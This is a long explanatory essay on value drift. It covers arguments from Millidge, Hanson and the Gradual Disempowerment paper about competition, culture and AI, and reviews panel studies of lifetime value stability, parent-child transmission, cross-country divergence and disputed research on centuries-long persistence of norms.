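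So values may remain exposed to competition for a very long time, which would be less alarming if competition tended to produce values that people like. Beren Millidge's *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) argues that it often does. People who cooperate can beat people who fight alone, so humans evolved affection and loyalty, along with anger at cheats. Many other animals have similar drives. Human societies later turned these drives into ideas such as honour, duty and justice, which Millidge regards as rules of thumb for maintaining cooperation.

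Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton have long competed fiercely in water that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has taken over. When one becomes common, others do well by specialising against it or living off it. An AI that did one thing extremely well might meet the same kind of resistance.

According to Millidge, cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. No participant can be strong enough to ignore the others. Participants must be able to gain from trade, meet repeatedly, and remember how others behaved. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, or they would have no use for a general rule against it. AI systems might fail to meet several of these conditions.

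Even where all of them hold, this explains kindness towards those who can return it much better than kindness towards those who can't. Cows and people who will be born in 500 years can't join a coalition. Concern for them may be a side effect of more useful feelings, and competition could gradually eliminate it while leaving ordinary cooperation intact.

### Hanson's opposite worry

More recently, in *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues with alarm that selection between cultures has become too weak. This sounds like the reverse of his 2021 prediction.

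Hanson starts with the idea that humans owe their success to copying one another. Farmers don't need to understand why a custom works, as long as groups with bad customs lose out to groups with better ones. Hanson says this worked well three hundred years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, each slow to change. War, famine and disease struck often, and when a culture adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. The conditions customs had to adapt to also changed slowly, with the world's population doubling about every thousand years.

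Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and a worldwide elite now shares a single culture to which the nations increasingly conform. This leaves much less variety for selection to act on. Selection is also weaker, because peace, health and wealth let cultures with bad customs survive. Meanwhile, culture changes faster. People admire activists who overturn old norms, usually for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms will help a society last. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so the conditions that customs must adapt to keep changing too.

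Hanson is worried about norms that people can't easily vary alone, such as when to marry, how long to study and what earns respect. A woman who marries at nineteen while her friends are at university bears most of the burden of the experiment herself. He thinks technology and business methods still evolve well, because a firm can try a new machine without asking anyone else and drop it if it fails.

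Hanson calls the result cultural drift, but he uses the term for both norms that change at random and norms that revert towards human nature once nothing holds them in place. He suggests that farming societies had to train people in self-control, hard work, religion and war, and that rich societies are now returning to something more like the life of foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and casual sex. If he is right, thousands of years of selection for farming norms left much of the older disposition intact. That would be evidence of a strong tendency for values to revert, which should reassure anyone worried about losing what foragers cared about but disappoint admirers of farming virtues.

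Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. A healthy species doesn't usually shrink in times of peace and plenty, yet birth rates have fallen in many of the richest and safest societies. He also mentions rising mental illness, drug addiction and excessive spending on education and medicine, but considers these less clear.

If current trends continued, he says, the world's population and economy would peak and then decline, and innovation would stop. Small religious groups that keep to themselves and have many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), would come to dominate the world within a few centuries. They might then grow rich and peaceful, and their own values might begin to drift.

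This fits the 2021 prediction better than it first appears. Weak selection lets norms drift for now, but the drift affects birth rates, and differences in birth rates eventually determine which norms survive. His proposed remedies do conflict. In 2021 he saw stopping evolution as the only escape, but one of his remedies for cultural drift is to strengthen evolution, perhaps by splitting the world into many isolated groups. He admits that this would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. He also doubts that people can easily reason their way to norms that work better.

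### Adaptive for whom?

Hanson calls a behaviour "maladaptive" if it reduces the number of one's descendants in the long run. He grants that people may not care about that, but argues that a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything they do care about.

Ideas can also succeed by spreading between people who aren't related. Many societies turned against slavery without slaveholders' families dying out. A belief that a good life includes a long education and few children might spread quickly even while the people who hold it leave fewer descendants. On that account, selection among ideas is as strong as ever but no longer favours the same things as selection among families. Nobody would have chosen the resulting change in values, and more variety might not prevent it, since it could just supply more catchy ideas.

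It is also unclear why adaptive norms should be better. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if the Amish replace today's liberal societies, selection is working, so it seems odd to call that a failure of cultural evolution. The losses Hanson fears, such as the end of open inquiry, are losses by the standards of the dying culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a sympathetic interviewer of Hanson's, also argues that there is something circular in his position, because he wants to save the parts of modern culture he treasures from natural selection but blames modern culture's troubles on people who resist natural selection.

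Hanson has answered that people are entitled to care about their own culture, just as Romans who loved theirs had reason to prevent its fall. This removes most of the paradox, because someone can reasonably want open inquiry to survive, notice that its supporters have few children, and look for ways to change that without giving up open inquiry. But the argument then depends on which parts of modern culture are worth saving, and biology can show only what saving them might require.

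These trends may not last. A group that doubles every twenty years grows about 33,000-fold in three centuries, so 300,000 people would become nearly 10 billion. If it doubled every forty years, it would reach only about 54 million. Slightly smaller families or more young people leaving could slow growth that much, and at least one of these seems likely over three centuries. Hanson has said he called this a "straightforward projection" to admit that it was naive, though he still thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario.

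The link between population and innovation is also disputed. The United Nations projects that the world's population will peak around 2080. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas, but Charles Jones, who developed one of the best-known models, described its results as a possibility rather than a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading researchers on cultural evolution, think that laboratories and formal education have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he has doubted that it will arrive in time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this doubt pessimistic, and AI progress since then has made it look more so.

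Low fertility is well measured, but it isn't clear that it reflects value drift. Hanson's suggested causes include contraception, which lets people enjoy sex without having children, and pensions, which provide security that once had to come from children. Both would reduce births even if people cared about the same things as their great-grandparents. If these causes explain the decline, norms have failed to keep up with new circumstances, but terminal values may hardly have changed. Evidence of value drift would have to show that people now care less about children for their own sake, which birth rates alone can't do.

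### When machines make the culture

Until recently, ideas could spread only through people, so ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. AI systems can write songs and slogans, decide who sees them and respond to them. If they come to do most of this work, culture could evolve in directions that no longer suit people, even if no AI intends it.

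AI could alter several parts of cultural evolution at once. It can produce far more versions of an idea and test them much faster. It may also change which versions succeed. A story that once had to please human readers might instead spread because recommendation software ranks it highly, or because other AI systems copy it.

AI systems already write a lot of what people read, and software chooses a large part of what they watch. These choices can clearly affect which ideas become popular. The claim that this influence will move human values away from human interests is still conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues support it with argument and historical analogy rather than measurements of what people care about. To test it, researchers would have to follow people for years, comparing those with different amounts of exposure to AI-made culture, and distinguish drift from learning.

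It is uncertain which way AI will first push values. Hanson expects AI to strengthen selection between cultures only if AI systems are free to develop cultures independent of human ones. Millidge points out that language models have learned about kindness, duty and justice from a vast amount of human writing, and understand these ideas well. A model that keeps drawing on that writing might pull its users back towards values they were losing. But this influence would weaken if later models learned mainly from earlier models' writing.

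## How much one person's values change over a lifetime

In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, or waves, that may span decades. If people's answers change and later return to what they were, some process is restoring them, at least within one lifetime.

Many of these studies use ten basic values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges them in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) is opposite power, for example, because it is hard to protect everyone's welfare while trying to dominate them. Neighbouring values form four broader groups: self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), conservation (tradition, conformity and security), self-enhancement (power and achievement) and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and usually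 hedonism).

A common test of values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate how much each one resembles them, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). One of the imaginary people wants to be very successful and likes to impress others. Some respondents give high marks to everything, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends subtracting each person's average mark from their scores. The adjusted scores show which values a person prioritizes, but not whether they have come to care less about everything equally.

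### Stability in rank and in the average

Rank-order stability is how closely people keep their positions relative to one another, measured as the correlation between their scores at two dates. If everyone rated security one point higher after ten years, the correlation would be 1 even though everyone had changed. If half went up a point and half went down a point, the average would stay the same but the correlation would fall. A study that reports only the average or only the correlation can therefore miss a lot of change.

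In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave a values questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28 and repeated it four and eight years later. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to participants, and achievement became less important.

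Teenagers' values seem less stable than adults'. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) tested 465 high-school students four times in three years, using a newer version of Schwartz's theory with 19 narrower values. Stability ranged from 0.30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to 0.56 for following rules. Some of the gap between teenagers and adults may come from the finer scale, but it is consistent with other research. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covered 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even when people went through potentially life-changing events.

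People might describe their values the same way each time merely because they have a fixed picture of themselves, so one check is to ask someone else. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's ratings of a person's values were as stable over three years as the person's own. This is some evidence that the values themselves are stable, though friends can also have a fixed picture of the person.

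The averages are harder to interpret. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) describes a study in which Milfont and colleagues followed New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Older people rated conservation values higher than younger people did, which suggests that people grow more conservative with age, but individuals' own ratings of these values fell during the study, fastest among the oldest. Ratings of the other three groups of values also fell, and since Milfont and colleagues used uncorrected ratings, people may simply have been giving lower ratings overall by the end.

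Two teams have analysed the same Dutch panel. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi used the 1,599 people who took part every time over 12 years, and found that universalism and self-direction rose while stimulation fell. People who stick with a survey for 12 years may be unusual, so Smallenbroek and Stanciu included anyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered enough questions at least once, which gave them 10,860 people over 11 years. They also found that universalism rose and stimulation fell, but self-direction did not change on average. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.23 over the 11 years.

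Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that about half of all the variation in people's values in their data was within individuals rather than between them. Steady trends in particular individuals accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation. Most of the variation within individuals was fluctuation with no lasting direction.

### What a correlation of 0.77 could mean

A four-year correlation isn't enough to predict how much people's values will change over a lifetime. Suppose the correlation of 0.77 is below 1 because people's values really changed, and they go on changing at the same rate. If people stay about as different from one another as before, the correlation is multiplied by 0.77 every four years. After 40 years it is 0.77¹⁰, or about 0.07, so someone's values at 25 barely predict their values at 65.

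Suppose that everyone has a fixed disposition, and that the correlation falls short of 1 only because people misread questions, tick the wrong box or have a bad day. These errors don't build up, so a correlation of 0.77 after four years would still be 0.77 after forty.

Retesting people after a short gap gives some idea of how much of the apparent change is measurement error. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks, when few people's values can have changed much. The four-year correlations for young adults are about the same, which suggests that measurement error explains most of their shortfall from a perfect correlation. But comparisons between samples are rough, and other studies with gaps of one to two years found a correlation of only 0.56.

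Measurement error may not explain all of the apparent change. If error alone would reduce the correlation to 0.75, an observed four-year correlation of 0.69 implies a true correlation of about 0.92. Compounded over 40 years, that would fall to 0.43.

### Active updating and settled dispositions

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) turned these two possibilities into testable models. In the active updating model, a person starts from their previous answer and adjusts it for whatever has happened since. Every change becomes the new starting point, as with the critic's marble on a flat table. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way. Current events may push them away from it in one interview but don't affect the next, much as a marble in a bowl rolls back after a push.

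Researchers need a third interview to tell whether people update their values or have settled dispositions, because both models allow answers to change between two interviews. If people whose second answer differed from their first were updating, their third answer should match their second. If they have settled dispositions, their first and second answers predict the third equally well, so about half of them should return to their first answer.

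For questions with more than two possible answers, Kiley and Vaisey used the equation

predicted third answer = *a* + *b* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

Here *b* measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and *φ* is the weight on the second. If people have settled dispositions, *φ* is 0.5, and if they update, it moves towards 1.

They applied this to 183 items in the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the items showed no sign of updating. Most values of *φ* were between 0.5 and 0.6.

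One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If people's underlying opinions were settled, about 129 of those 257 would be expected to give the new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the people who had lastingly changed their minds.

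That estimate is probably too low by half. If 37 people had really changed, all 37 would have kept their new answer, along with half of the other 220, for a total of 147. But 37 people is only 1.6% of the sample, and this item showed more updating than three quarters of the other items.

Even so, small rates add up. If 1.6% of the people who had not yet changed their minds did so every two years, about 28% of the original group would have changed their minds after 40 years.

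Some items showed more updating, including all six questions about gay rights, at a time when leading politicians were changing their own positions. Churchgoing, party membership and gun ownership also showed more updating, and these have something external to sustain them, such as a congregation or a gun in the house. Updating varied with age for 22 items, and on most of these younger people updated more. For example, there was no evidence that people over 30 updated their views on whether people can be trusted.

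In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley tried a different statistical method that used every answer instead of only predicting the last one. They analysed the survey's three panels separately, which gave 536 sets of data from the same 183 items. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items favoured updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar, none of which is much like a terminal value.

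The 2020 method misses value drift when everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because *a* absorbs the whole shift and *φ* doesn't reflect it. A country whose citizens all came to care a little less about honesty could therefore appear to have stable values. The second method can detect such a shift, and Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with no change even in the average fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably. But each panel lasted only four years, which is too short to rule out a slow trend.

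### What longer panels add

In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch used six panel surveys, some of them decades long, from five countries. He modeled each person's change as a straight line with its own starting level and slope, so that people could move steadily in different directions. The model also allows for delayed effects of earlier experience, as when someone's childhood shapes their view of family life only once they have children.

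Of Lersch's 428 measures, 297 favoured the model with lasting individual change, 112 favoured settled dispositions, and none favoured active updating. He concluded that people go on changing in lasting ways throughout life, which seems to contradict Kiley and Vaisey.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) point out that both sides classified items by whether they showed any lasting change. Almost every item will show some, given enough people and enough years. The changes Lersch found averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations per decade, a pace at which a person would move 0.28 standard deviations in 40 years.

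Edelmann and colleagues therefore measured how much people changed. For 609 items from seven panels, they set aside short-term fluctuation and error, then divided the remaining variation into stable differences between people and steady change within people. Change within people made up about 9% of that variation for the median item and no more than 26% for any item. The highest figures tended to be for items like life satisfaction or confidence in particular leaders, where the person's circumstances or the leaders themselves may have changed. Views on gender roles and civil liberties hardly changed.

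These results are good evidence that adults' values don't drift freely, but weaker evidence that they don't drift far enough to matter, because the 9% is relative to the differences between people, which are large. A devout man could lose a good part of his faith over thirty years, enough to horrify his younger self, and still be much closer to that younger self than to an atheist. The share also usually rose when Edelmann and colleagues followed the same question for longer, so it is probably higher over a whole adult life.

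The disposition a woman had formed by about 20 still draws her back at 60, but this pull does not outlast her, so a society can change completely as [each generation](#) replaces the last.

### Whether people can foresee the change

People's own impressions of how much they change are a poor substitute for panel studies. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, how much they expected them to change in the next, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people wrongly think they have finally become the person they will remain.

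Underestimating how much one's preferences will change could be expensive. "The End of History Illusion" describes an experiment in which some people said how much they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said how much they would pay now to see their favourite band from ten years ago. The first group offered 61% more.

In *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), the psychologist Christian Jarrett objected that nobody had gone back ten years later to see whether the predictions were wrong. People may instead have misremembered how much they had changed. And someone who expects to change, but doesn't know whether they will become more outgoing or more shy, makes the safest guess by predicting no change. The band experiment wasn't a fair comparison either, since people know whether their old favourites went on to make bad albums.

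Quoidbach and colleagues compared their personality results with a separate study that had followed people for about ten years. The change it recorded was close to what their own participants remembered and much larger than what participants predicted, but it used a different questionnaire. Jarrett notes that they made no such check for values. The panel studies suggest that people's memories of how their values changed could be less accurate than their predictions. If adults' values change only about as much as Lersch's measures did, the people who expected little change were roughly right.

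Newer evidence supports the idea that people underestimate how much personality changes. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list. Yet in eight panels with 166,971 participants, average trait levels changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income did, and often more. Because the question was about people in general, respondents didn't have to guess the direction of their own change. But traits such as sociability are not values, and a person can become more outgoing without caring about anything new.

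### What ten values leave out

The 2010 claim was about detail, and ten scores capture little of it. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such scores leave out. The data came from 80,814 people who had taken an online quiz to find out which *Star Wars* character they resembled. The quiz included 20 questions about values, two for each of Schwartz's ten, and the researchers tried to predict people's ages from their answers. The four broad groups of values explained about 4% of the variation in age, the ten values about 10%, and the 20 separate answers about 12%.

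The separate answers did better partly because some of them were related to age in opposite ways. The conformity score, for example, averaged answers to a question about respect and one about behaving properly. Among people whose other answers were the same, those who cared more about respect tended to be older, while those who cared more about behaving properly tended to be younger. Averaging the two answers hides most of this. The quiz compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't show that anyone changed, but the same averaging could hide changes within a person.

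An average score can hide a change in one value. In the Dutch panel, benevolence is the average of four ratings out of seven, for being truthful, helpful, loving and open. A man might rate all four at 6 when he is twenty, then stop caring about honesty after ten years in a crooked office. At thirty he rates truthfulness at 3, but he now has small children and rates each of the others at 7. His benevolence score is still 6, so a researcher comparing the two averages would record no change.

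Comparing answers to single questions over time would reveal some people's changes in values, but not everyone's. A man might say at both 20 and 60 that helping people matters a great deal to him, but mean strangers on the other side of the world at 20 and his grandchildren at 60.

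## How values pass from one generation to the next

Adults' settled dispositions die with them, so whether a society keeps its values depends on what children pick up from their parents and everyone else.

### What children take from their parents

*The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) compared 3,751 Germans, aged 25 on average, with both of their parents. Interviewers questioned each family member separately, asking them to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and to say how far they agreed with three statements about trust, such as "In general, one can trust people".

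For each standard deviation a mother scored higher on willingness to take risks, her child scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher on average, holding the father's score constant. The figure for fathers was 0.16. For trust, it was 0.24 for mothers and 0.16 for fathers. The simple correlation between a child and one parent is slightly higher, at about 0.2 for risk and 0.3 for trust, because husbands and wives tend to resemble each other. Both parents' answers together accounted for only 7% of the variation in children's willingness to take risks and 12% of the variation in their trust.

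Measurement error probably makes the resemblance look weaker than it is. If these answers were about as repeatable as values scores are over six weeks, a measured correlation of 0.3 would imply a true correlation of about 0.4. Neither attitude is clearly a terminal value, though; trust, for example, is largely a belief about how other people behave.

Research on other attitudes gives similar results. *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?* (Degner and Dalege, 2013) combined 131 studies of how parents and children feel about other social groups, with more than 45,000 parent–child pairs. It found a medium-sized correlation between parents' and children's attitudes, which in psychology usually means about 0.3. *Politics across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers, 2009) used a survey of Americans who finished high school in 1965, along with their parents and later their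 children. Children's political views were more like their parents' when the family often discussed politics and the parents' views stayed consistent.

A correlation between parents' and children's values doesn't prove that the parents passed them on. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* describes how researchers questioned this inference using data on 4,852 parent–child pairs. In a country split evenly between two parties, a girl who chose her party by tossing a coin would agree with her mother half the time. If the correlation between mothers and daughters were 0.3, they would agree 65% of the time, so most of their agreement would be expected by chance.

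Parents and children may hold similar values for reasons other than teaching. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* argues that children also influence their parents, and that both respond to the same surroundings. Comparisons of adopted and biological children suggest that genes explain part of the resemblance in political and religious attitudes, and upbringing explains another part.

Dohmen and colleagues checked whether parents and children were alike merely because they lived in the same place. They matched each child with a random parent from the same region, and repeated this 500 times. The correlations were always positive, but much weaker than those between children and their real parents. So both the family and the place where a child grows up matter.

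### Why families forget faster than societies

Suppose that a correlation of 0.3 between parent and child comes entirely from upbringing, and that only parents pass on values. The correlation with a grandparent is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and after five generations it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. If the true parent-child correlation is 0.4, the five-generation figure is about 0.01, so an ancestor's values from 150 years ago would be of almost no use in predicting a person's values today.

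This concerns only the differences between families, though it looks like rapid value drift. Suppose that people in a town rate the importance of honesty at 7 out of 10 on average, and one couple rate it at 9. Their children keep 30% of the two-point difference and otherwise learn from teachers, friends and employers, so they average 7.6. Their grandchildren average 7.18, and after five generations the family averages 7.005. By then the family is almost indistinguishable from the rest of the town, where the average is still 7.

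The pull on this family draws it back towards whatever the town currently believes. If the town's average falls to 5, later generations of the family will follow. Schools and neighbours can therefore keep a family's values close to those of its society even while the society's own values drift.

Random copying errors have little effect on the average in a large population because they mostly cancel out. Suppose each child misjudges the community's standard of honesty by a point or so in either direction, independently of the others (a standard deviation of 1). In a village with 100 children per generation, the average of these errors has a standard deviation of 0.1. If nothing corrects the errors, the typical drift over 100 generations is 1 point. In a country with a million children per generation, it is only 0.01 points over the same period.

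Errors that everyone shares don't cancel out. If a new school curriculum makes every child care 0.1 points less about honesty, the average falls by 0.1 however many children there are. So in a large society, the emulation critic's worry about small losses applies mainly to errors that many people share, such as those caused by a war, a broadcaster or a change in how people earn a living.

Some evidence suggests that children learn from the people around them as well as from their parents. Dohmen and colleagues found that children were more trusting in regions where other people were more trusting, even after allowing for their parents' answers. This could be because trusting people move to trusting places, but the result was only slightly weaker among children who still lived with their parents and probably hadn't chosen where to live.

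### Changing minds and replacing people

A society's values can change even if no adult's do. In cohort replacement, older people die and younger people who grew up differently take their place. Since most adults' views are fairly settled, cohort replacement is an obvious explanation for large changes in public opinion.

Many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage as adults. In the General Social Survey, about 11% of adults agreed in 1988 that same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and about 68% agreed in 2018. Roughly half of the adults in 2018 had been children or not yet born in 1988. Even if all of them had approved, support would still have been under 60% if no older people had changed their minds. Millions of older people must therefore have changed theirs, which fits the finding that Americans updated their views on gay rights more than on most things.

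The test for telling drift from learning is whether the earlier self would accept the change. It is harder to apply when one generation replaces another, because a grandson who has always approved of same-sex marriage has no earlier self who objected. One could ask instead whether his grandparents would have accepted his view if they had known what he knows. Some older people did change their minds, which is some evidence that his grandparents might have too. But it isn't strong evidence unless researchers know why those people changed their minds, since they may have been conforming to a new fashion rather than learning something.

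### Whether countries are growing apart

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. The political scientist Christian Welzel uses it to measure "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, Welzel found that these values had become stronger in almost every nation surveyed. They rose fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which used the survey to study attitudes to sexual freedom, reports that the rise continued in the 2011 to 2014 round.

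Wealth may be part of the reason. Across 49 nations, Welzel found that countries that became richer also came to hold stronger emancipative values, and that the reverse was true. But many countries had missed the earlier survey waves, so he filled some of the gaps by projecting their later trends backwards. This method would hide any unevenness in the pace at which a country's values changed.

Countries' values can move in the same direction nearly everywhere and still become less alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in every wave up to 2022. They put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the countries' averages were spread. The spread tended to grow over time for 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most on questions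 about personal freedom. Between the first wave and the last, it rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

Jackson and Medvedev illustrate this with Australia and Pakistan, which were fairly close at first on obedience:

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
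| Say obedience is an important quality in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| How justifiable divorce is (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two countries moved in opposite directions on obedience. Both became more tolerant of divorce, but Australia changed faster, so the gap between them widened from 0.35 to 0.59.

Jackson and Medvedev checked whether changes in which countries took part could explain the result. They looked at 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and found that these were also further apart in the later two decades than in the first. The general trend was small, though, and for the seven questions with the largest increases, the spread stopped growing after about the fifth of the seven waves.

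When hardly anyone in any country thinks homosexuality is justifiable, countries' averages can't be far apart. If the average then rises from 0.1 to 0.7 in half the countries and stays at 0.1 in the rest, the spread grows a great deal. It will shrink again if the other countries follow later, but forty years of data aren't enough to show whether they will.

Wealth alone doesn't determine how values change either. Incomes grew by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Canadians also came to care less about teaching children to work hard, while people in Hong Kong came to care more. Values have become more similar among countries in the same region, but regions have moved apart. The divergence between regions fits poorly with Hanson's account of nations conforming to one worldwide elite culture, though elites may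 be converging worldwide while their fellow citizens are not.

Divergence is partly reassuring for someone worried about value drift, because a value that people abandon in one region may survive in another and could spread again from there. But it also means that values in at least some of these countries have changed since 1981, and nothing in the survey suggests that they are changing back.

### Norms that seem to last for centuries

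Some economists think societies keep certain values for a very long time. They look for places where something in the distant past predicts what people do or believe today.

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) found that the descendants of people who farmed with ploughs have less equal views about men and women today, and that fewer of the women have jobs. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so where people used ploughs, men did most of the field work and women worked more in the home. Women did more of the farming where people used hoes or digging sticks.

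Societies with unequal views may have been more likely to take up the plough. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues compared places by whether their land suited crops that benefit more from ploughing, such as wheat, or less, such as millet. They also studied daughters of immigrants in the United States. Although these women live under the same laws and in the same economy, those whose parents came from countries with a history of ploughing were less likely to work. This suggests that families or immigrant communities carry part of the norm with them.

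*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) examines whether antisemitism persisted in German towns over centuries. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many towns, but not all, blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them. Nearly six centuries later, the towns with medieval pogroms had more attacks on Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party than the other towns. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

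Families alone could hardly have preserved such a difference. About nineteen generations separate the plague from the 1920s, and 0.3¹⁹ is about one in ten billion. Towns would have had to keep about 89% of their differences in each generation for even a weak correlation of 0.1 to remain. That is possible if children learn from a whole town, through its sermons, plays and festivals. Newcomers would probably weaken the link, because they learned their values somewhere else.

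Groups can keep differing in their values even if nobody passes those values on. People in one valley might trust strangers less than people in another because their valley has always been easy to raid. If everyone forgot their norms overnight, the people in the exposed valley might soon become suspicious again. The landscape would still act as a restoring force, but only as long as the raids continued.

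### How much of the persistence is real

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *Understanding Persistence* that many of these results could be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, and many characteristics follow broad geographic trends. Italy's north and south differ in income, climate and much else, so almost any characteristic that varies from north to south will appear to predict most of the others. When Kelly made simple adjustments for such trends in 25 prominent studies, the effects typically shrank by more than half.

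In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) used simulations to show how easily similarities between neighbouring places can mislead researchers. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" score. The two scores were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar scores. Researchers usually take a t-statistic, a measure of a result's strength, above about 2 as evidence of a real link, because chance should produce one that far from zero only about 5% of the time. Without correcting for the similarity between neighbours, 38% of the simulations passed this test and 8% had t-statistics above 4.

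This is because 250 towns that resemble their neighbours provide much less information than 250 unrelated ones. In this simulation, they provided about as much information about an average as 12 independent towns would have, so a researcher who treats them as 250 independent towns will be far too confident.

Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies, allowing for both geographical trends and similarities between neighbours. Only two of the 30 remained significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. If none of the effects were real, one or two would be expected to pass the 5% test by chance. When they split the data into large regions, the relationship was reversed in at least one region in two thirds of the studies.

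These results are a serious problem for the literature as a whole, but they don't show that the past has no effect. Conley and Kelly themselves acknowledge that the data may be too weak to reveal an effect of any size. They also tested only one result from each paper, while the best persistence studies rely on several kinds of evidence, some of it less exposed to the problem. Voigtländer and Voth compared towns with others close by, which removes most broad regional trends. The daughters of immigrants in the plough study live among one another, wherever their parents came from. A critic can still object that their parents' countries are neighbours and differ in many ways besides ploughing.

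Statisticians also disagree about how to make the correction. In the most common method, the researcher chooses how far apart two places must be before treating them as unrelated. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) finds that choosing too short or too long a distance makes results look more certain than they are. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) suggests using data on many other characteristics to see which places resemble one another, since nearby places aren't always more alike than distant ones. A better correction might therefore change which results remain statistically significant.

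It is also hard to say how long values last in general. *LATE for History* (2021) models the past as persisting more strongly in some places than in others. In that model, studies like the one on ploughs, which use a feature such as soil to isolate the effect of history, give more weight to places where history has left a stronger mark. A finding that an old norm still matters could be true of those places but weak evidence about the rest.

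Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, propose that when prehistoric people migrated, the culture they had inherited no longer suited their surroundings. Parents then passed on adapted versions of it, neighbours borrowed from one another, and groups with more suitable customs did better. The theory predicts that the more the environments of peoples' ancestors differed, the more their cultures should differ today. It also predicts that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations should still be more culturally diverse, even though living together makes people more alike. Data on folklore, music, images of common concepts and people's stated values fit these predictions.

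If Galor and colleagues are right, very old events still influence how cultures differ. But their theory is mostly about why inherited values change, so it gives little reason to think people can preserve them. Two peoples could remain very different for 10,000 years while each lost nearly all of its ancestors' values.

### What gets through, and what leaves a record

Some values seem to pass between generations more easily than others. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* cites research on 98 East German families in which parents and their student children were more alike in self-transcendence, such as concern for other people's welfare, than in self-enhancement, such as the desire for power. The sample is small and comes from one place, but concern for others could plausibly last better because nearly every adult a child meets encourages it.

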